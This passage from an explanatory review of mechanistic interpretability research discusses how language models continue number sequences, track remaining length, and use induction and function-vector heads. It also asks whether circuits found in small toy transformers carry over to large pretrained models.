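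Lan, Torr and Barez call their work on larger steps preliminary and leave open whether the model handles "+2" and "×2" differently. Both rules fit 2, 4, and only the third term distinguishes them. Their ablations also can't distinguish between the three candidate solutions for a constant step (a stored table, "add 2" and "repeat the last difference"). The activation patching described earlier, between 2, 4, 6 and 4, 5, 6, would be more informative.

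### Finding a difference and adding it

A harder task gives more direct evidence about differences. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests that model on sequences of 29 numbers in which no number repeats, but the differences between neighbours begin to repeat partway through. One sequence contains the run 411, 417, 409 and ends with 444, 450. The last difference is +6. Earlier, the +6 from 411 to 417 is followed by −8, so the answer is 450 − 8 = 442.

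An ordinary induction head can't solve this, because 450 has not occurred before and 442 is not in the prompt. The model would need induction over differences, like the hypothetical circuit for 2, 3, 7, 8, 12 described earlier.

The researchers first fitted linear regressions to estimate numbers from the model's internal states. From about the seventh layer, they could recover the difference of −8 at the position of the 409. This shows that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it.

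A causal test patched states from this kind of sequence into a run on 100, 100, 100 and so on. It inserted the state from one earlier position at a time, together with the final position's queries, so that attention would use the same search criteria as before. If the model adds a retrieved difference to the latest number, inserting the state from the 409 should make it predict 100 − 8 = 92. The probability of the expected number rose when patching began at about layer 14 or later, and the effect was concentrated at the expected position.

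This result also counts against a different shortcut. The second half of each sequence is the first half plus a constant (33 in the example), so a model could get 442 by adding 33 to 409. But that method gives no reason to expect 92 in the run of 100s.

Because the researchers inserted the queries, the test doesn't show how the model finds the right position. To examine this, they swapped the keys at two neighbouring numbers, so that attention would tend to go to the wrong difference. The wrong answer became more likely, but the right answer remained the more likely of the two. They interpret this as evidence that the model relies more on matching differences than on position alone.

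The model's overall performance is less impressive than the paper's description suggests. Its average error was 4.27, but the differences between consecutive numbers mostly lay between −9 and 9, so repeating the last number shown would give an average error of about 5. The reported R² of 0.996 (where 1 means perfect prediction) is high mainly because the numbers ranged from 0 to 999. If the correct answers were spread evenly over that range, repeating the last number shown would score even higher. The model could still have given many exact answers and a few very bad ones. The researchers ran their patching experiments on 100 sequences that the model continued correctly, so the mechanism they found describes how it produces correct answers.

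With a constant step, the model wouldn't need the search. It would only have to add the latest difference, which is already the right one. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model adds, using questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that it computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and then converts 14 into February, rather than counting round a circle of twelve months.

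They tested this by patching between the two kinds of question. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the state for "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. For 63% of the months questions that the model had failed, the patched sum was correct, so the error in those cases came from converting a number such as 30 into a month.

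Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. Removing them lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond periodically, for example to every second, fifth or tenth number, and each group narrows down the answer. Removing just the two neurons that separate odd from even moved some probability to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

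The question stated the step in these experiments, so the model didn't have to infer it. Still, the two studies of Llama-3.1-8B are consistent. In the months task, the size of the step reached the last position at about layer 15, and the MLP in layer 18 combined it with the starting month. In the sequence task, the model also began retrieving the difference at about layer 15. It seems plausible that the model sends a difference found in 2, 4, 6 to the same 28 neurons. Removing those neurons and asking for the next term would be an easy test.

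### Knowing how much is left

A model that has to write ten numbers must also stop after the tenth. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a circuit in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that tracks the remaining length. Despite the paper's title, they did not study lists such as 5, 4, 3. The circuit is closer to the part of the toy counting task in which the network had to write a stop symbol at the right point.

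One experiment used requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." The model almost always wrote exactly the requested number of words for lengths up to ten. The experiment then patched internal states from a request for a shorter sentence into a request for a longer one. Patching at the token "-word", just after the number, made the model much more likely to write "telescope" where the shorter sentence would end. This worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and then largely stopped, which suggests that later positions receive the target length in layer 18.

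Three heads in that layer attended substantially to the token. One was most active early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third just before the end. Their combined output grew steadily as the sentence approached its target, whatever the target was. The patching gives causal evidence about where the model stores the length, but the researchers identified the three heads by the size of their outputs.

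The model can also infer an unstated length. Given two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will be about as long. The researchers replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then tended to predict that the third string would end at the shorter length. The states at the closing marks evidently store each string's length.

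The heads compare this stored length with the current position. Their keys represent target lengths as points along a curve, and their queries represent positions along a similar one. For two of the heads, key and query match best when the position equals the target length. The third head's best match is skewed towards longer targets, which fits its activity early in the sentence.

To see where else the model uses these heads, the researchers turned the heads' outputs into detectors and ran them on web text and chat logs. The detectors responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, lists of coin tosses and table cells padded to a fixed width. These examples were selected from the strongest responses, so they show the variety of uses, but not how often the model relies on the heads or whether it would fail without them.

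## Which findings from small models hold in large ones?

A finding from a small model can carry over to a large one in several ways. The large model may contain the same component, such as an induction head, or the same circuit of connected components. It may acquire an ability with the same sudden jump during training. Even if none of these holds, the methods that worked on the small model may still work on the large one. Each kind of transfer needs its own evidence, because a large model could, for example, contain many induction heads that contribute little to the task being studied.

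### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Elhage and colleagues showed how induction heads copy repeated text in two-layer models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later proposed that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. For this to be true, the heads must do more than copy. A literal induction head completes A B … A with B, but a "fuzzy" one would also predict B after A if the earlier pair only resembled A and B. It could therefore help translate a sentence by finding the matching word in another language.

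The researchers measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, to see how much the extra context helps. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this measure rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th. Induction heads formed during this rise. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

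Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so the researchers also tested the link by altering the models. They gave some models smeared keys, the change described earlier that lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then did learn from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the measured in-context learning.

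The researchers did not run these ablations on their largest models because of the computation required. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, and the time to test each head grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Testing a model 1,000 times as large therefore takes about 10,000 times as long. For large models, they relied partly on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also attended to matching words in other languages. Another was tested on lines that each followed one of four templates, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same template as the current one. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and not to "grey bird".

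Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They added that their case is stronger for the jump than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change later while the measure stayed the same.

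### Two ablation studies that seem to disagree

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the missing ablations on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads that most strongly showed the induction attention pattern on repeated random tokens. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

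Their tasks were few-shot, meaning the prompt contained several solved examples before the question. In the repetition task, strings such as XHXH had the label "Foo" and random strings "Bar". This table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy, in percent, with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Pattern labelled "Foo" | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
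|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (XHXH) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (VDDD) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (XBVBX) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit then animal | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

The last task required more than literal copying, because if the question was "mango shark", no example pair contained "mango". InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern with smaller drops. On the repetition task, its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4% without the top 1% of induction heads.

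Crosbie and Shutova also tried keeping the heads but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. This hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B, and more than removing them in InternLM2-20B. On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much the ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with no examples. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B cut this improvement by 64%, while removing random heads cut it by 12%.

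A different kind of head could explain some of these results. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads whose output represents the task, such as "give the capital of this country". To find them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, replace the head's output with the average, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

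*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

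This correlation affects ablation results. When the researchers ignored it and removed induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

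Yin and Steinhardt's results conflict with those of Olsson and colleagues largely because the two groups used different measures. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their own ablations using Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Induction heads then mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Oddly, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most non-induction heads increased this measure, apparently because the damaged model predicted early tokens worse and so had more to gain from context.

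Crosbie and Shutova also used few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain the conflict with their results. They did not separate the two kinds of head, so some of the heads they removed may have been function-vector heads. Their attention-blocking test doesn't settle this. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, function-vector heads attend most strongly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would. Some of the important heads in GPT-J attended to the answers on few-shot prompts but showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

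The tasks also differ in whether copying can produce the answer. In the letter tasks, "Foo" and "Bar" are already in the prompt, whereas the capital of a new country usually isn't. Repeating the letter tasks on Llama-3-8B with its induction heads removed and its function-vector heads intact would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks.

The dispute is also partly about definitions. Olsson and colleagues expected the same heads to copy random tokens and match abstract patterns. They could reasonably count a head that scores highly on both tests as an induction head, while Yin and Steinhardt exclude such a head and attribute its effect to neither group. Large models clearly contain heads that continue repeated text, but it isn't settled how much these heads contribute to learning a task from examples.

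Even where induction heads do contribute, they may depend more on other heads than they do in a two-layer model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used sequences in which a hidden context determines which token follows which. Removing certain other heads, which carried information about that context, made the induction heads attend to the wrong tokens more often and lowered the models' accuracy. Removing random heads did much less harm.

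### Does the same circuit appear at every size?

Indirect object identification, a standard test of circuits, uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied this task and three other simple ones in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They looked for circuits at up to 154 points in a training run of 300 billion tokens.

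The circuit for the names task works in three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in most of the models duplicate-token heads, detect that John has appeared before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy the name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of John.

For each step, the researchers measured the effect of removing the proposed heads as a share of the effect of removing every head that could have influenced that step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It also stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed.

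The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one after about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost that behaviour near the end of training, as head 11.0 gained more of it. Performance on the tasks hardly changed. A statement about a particular head, such as 9.1 in GPT-2 Small, may therefore hold for only part of training even if the account of the whole circuit holds throughout.

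The models also differed. Pythia-160m did not use duplicate-token heads, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models with the names task, but earlier work had found that they made GPT-2's answers worse. A component can therefore keep its basic function across models but have the opposite effect on a task.

Tigges and colleagues tested the full algorithm on only one task and in one family of models that share an architecture and training data. They warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions. Their smallest successful model was a language model with 160 million parameters, so the results support transfer from a moderately small language model to a larger one, but they don't show that a network trained on a synthetic task will learn the same circuit.

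### A much smaller solution to the names task

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested a synthetic version of the task. The prompts used six names and had a fixed form. For example, given a start token, John, Mary, John and a marker, the network had to predict Mary. The network had one layer, vectors of eight numbers, and no MLP or normalisation. With one attention head, it gave each of the two names about 50% probability, but with two heads it was always right.

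The fixed form allows a simple solution with two heads. One can attend to the first two names and raise both their scores, while the other attends to the third name and lowers its score. After A B A, the first head raises A and B, the second lowers A, and B ends up with the highest score. After A B B, the same steps give A. Neither head has to detect that a name has been repeated. The networks in the repeated-letter study seem to have used a similar process of elimination.

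A single head can't pick out the name that appears only once if its attention depends only on position, because it applies the same output-value circuit to all three names. If it raises the scores of the names it attends to, it raises the repeated name's score at least as much as the other's. If it lowers them, names outside the prompt score highest.

The trained network approximately matched this solution. The first head's output pointed mostly in the direction "correct name plus incorrect name", and the second's mostly in the direction "correct name minus incorrect name", so adding them cancels the incorrect name. However, the second head's attention also depended on which name had been repeated.

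Perfect accuracy is weak evidence that the network learned a rule, because every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences and Adhikari reports no test on held-out sequences. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in larger networks, a network with somewhat over 400 parameters could store around 1,500 bits. Memorizing 60 answers chosen from six names takes only about 155 bits.

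The heads' attention patterns are evidence against memorisation. The first head still attended to the first two positions when Adhikari replaced all the name vectors with their average. The second head's attention followed a regular pattern for each of the two possible orders. There is no obvious reason why a network that had stored 60 unrelated answers would show these patterns, but averages over many sequences can hide exceptions. A better test would be to withhold all four sequences for a few of the 15 pairs of names.

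Adhikari argues that circuits in pretrained models may be needlessly complex because those models have to perform many tasks at once. The experiment doesn't test this, because GPT-2's version of the task is also harder. Names can appear almost anywhere in ordinary sentences, so a head can't find them by position alone. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by still training on a single task but varying the positions of the names. Including prompts with three different names, one of them chosen at random as the answer, would also help. If a multi-step circuit then appeared, the need to perform many tasks could not be the reason.

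Small changes to the network also changed its solution. Adhikari trained a version with two layers of one head each. Where the second layer attended and what it copied both depended heavily on information from the first. This is somewhat closer to the Pythia circuit, in which earlier heads influence where the name-mover heads attend.

### Does training follow the same course?

Induction heads appear at a similar point in training across a wide range of model sizes. Olsson and colleagues saw them form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and Tigges and colleagues saw them soon after 2 billion. In Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, they emerged around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The sudden jump seen in toy models therefore also occurs in much larger ones.

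Larger models did not always learn faster. On the names task, Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned at about the same rate as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks roughly in order of how often the tasks come up in the training data. All the Pythia models used the same data, which could explain the similar timing. Models trained on a very different dataset might therefore need a different number of tokens.

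Later stages of training are harder to study in small experiments. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and many of them had been induction heads first. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that later became induction heads. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else, but think this fits poorly with the damage caused by removing those that have low induction scores.

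These changes would justify Olsson and colleagues' warning that the mechanism might not stay the same after the jump. They also loosely resemble what Singh and colleagues saw in long training runs, where toy networks gradually stopped copying. But the toy networks moved towards stored answers, while the language models kept learning from the prompt.

### Which limits survive pretraining?

Pretraining might remove weaknesses that small transformers have. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this on copying and retrieval. They started from a theory of which tasks transformers can learn to perform on longer inputs than those in training. Like the conjecture by Zhou and colleagues, the theory describes tasks in a restricted programming language. If a suitable program exists for every length, transformers are guaranteed to succeed on longer inputs under an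 idealised model of training. Earlier experiments suggest that they fail if no such program exists.

In the list 7, 2, 9, 7, 4, for example, 2 comes after the first 7 and 4 comes after the last 7. The theory predicts that a transformer can learn to find the number after the first 7 in lists of any length, but not the number after the last 7. It makes the same predictions for looking left, to the number before a 7, as for looking right, to the number after it.

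The researchers prompted Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on lists of up to 50 tokens. They also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens.

| Task | Predicted to work on longer inputs | Pretrained models | Fine-tuned GPT-2 on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the neighbour of an item that occurs once | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
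| Find the neighbour of an item's first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of an item's last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy drops |
| Copy a list without repeats | Yes | Better forwards than backwards | Perfect |
| Copy a list with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards | Accuracy drops |

The theory matched the fine-tuning results in every row, but it did not predict how the pretrained models would respond to prompts. Their preference for the right-hand neighbour came from pretraining and largely disappeared with fine-tuning. The researchers traced this preference to attention heads. Removing induction heads severely damaged forward copying but barely affected backward copying. Removing the corresponding heads that attend one step to the left severely damaged backward copying and left forward copying almost unchanged.

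The models scored nearly perfectly on lists with repeats but did worse on longer text. When they copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin-style filler, almost all their errors began at ambiguous tokens, which are followed by different tokens in different places. A simple induction head should fail at the same points. This evidence is weaker if ambiguous tokens were common, because even random errors would then often begin at them. Such tokens may be very common in filler text with a small vocabulary.

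The fine-tuning evidence comes from one model, and the researchers reported only runs in which the training loss reached zero. They also left open whether the limit matters much in practice for models already trained on very long inputs.

### Which methods still work?

Repeating a block of random tokens is a toy task that has become a standard test for induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova used blocks of 50 random tokens to find these heads in pretrained models, as did Yin and Steinhardt.

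Reading an algorithm from the weights has transferred less well. Elhage and colleagues did this in models without MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues found it much more complicated in large models and defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. Crosbie and Shutova point out that a head that behaves like an induction head may not use the same mechanism.

Patching and ablation still work in principle, but researchers often have to approximate them. Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how important each connection was, because testing the connections one by one would have taken too long. Even so, they did not search for circuits in the two largest Pythia models. They kept the smallest circuit they could find that preserved 80% of performance, and they note that there is no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

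### The case for and against toy tasks

The strongest argument against toy tasks is that simplifying a problem can remove the difficulty that shaped the large model's solution. In the names task, for example, the fixed positions made the network easy to understand but also gave it a shortcut that ordinary sentences don't allow. Nanda's doubts about toy models, described earlier, were similar.

Another objection is that scale and varied training data may give large models abilities that never appear in a network trained on one task. Veitsman and colleagues tested this possibility. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) conclude that their results challenge strong versions of universality, the idea that different networks learn the same mechanisms. Their objection applies to small language models as well as synthetic tasks, because the balance between the two kinds of head changed within the same family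 of models.

Defenders can reply that a toy model doesn't have to be a miniature copy of a large one. Adhikari (2025) presents the names network as a controlled setting for studying simple computations that may occur in larger models. On this view, even a mismatch is useful because it gives researchers a specific question to study, such as whether the extra steps in GPT-2 arise because positions vary. Tigges and colleagues argue that researchers can save a lot of computing by doing some of the work on small models, if circuits often keep the same structure across sizes.

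The best evidence that findings from small models hold in large ones is that theory developed for small transformers correctly predicted which tasks a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters would fail on longer inputs. That prediction concerned a limit of the architecture, but predictions about which of several possible circuits training will produce have a weaker record. Barez and colleagues (2026) report growing calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims, which seems a sensible standard for both defenders and critics of toy models.

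### What would support a claim of transfer?

A component should have the same causal role in both models, not just a similar attention pattern. If a toy network continues 2, 4, 6 by using a head that copies the previous term, the corresponding head in a large model should pass the patching test between 2, 4, 6 and 4, 5, 6 described earlier. Removing that head should also impair sequence continuation more than removing other heads that matter just as much to the model in general. Researchers also need to rule out overlap with other kinds of head, as Yin and Steinhardt tried to do.

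The models should also make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared right answers, because different methods can produce the same right answer. When induction heads formed in the models studied by Olsson and colleagues, predictions for a passage from *Harry Potter* changed as copying would predict. They improved for phrases that had already appeared in the passage, but became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", which came after two instances of "Mrs Dursley".

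Finally, researchers should state what they expect before they examine the large model, including which result would count against the claim. The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues, for example, tested a prediction that followed from their hypothesis. A good prediction for sequences would name the prompts, the component and the expected change in the answer. Researchers should then test it in more than one family of models, since a familiar component can help in Pythia and do harm in GPT-2.
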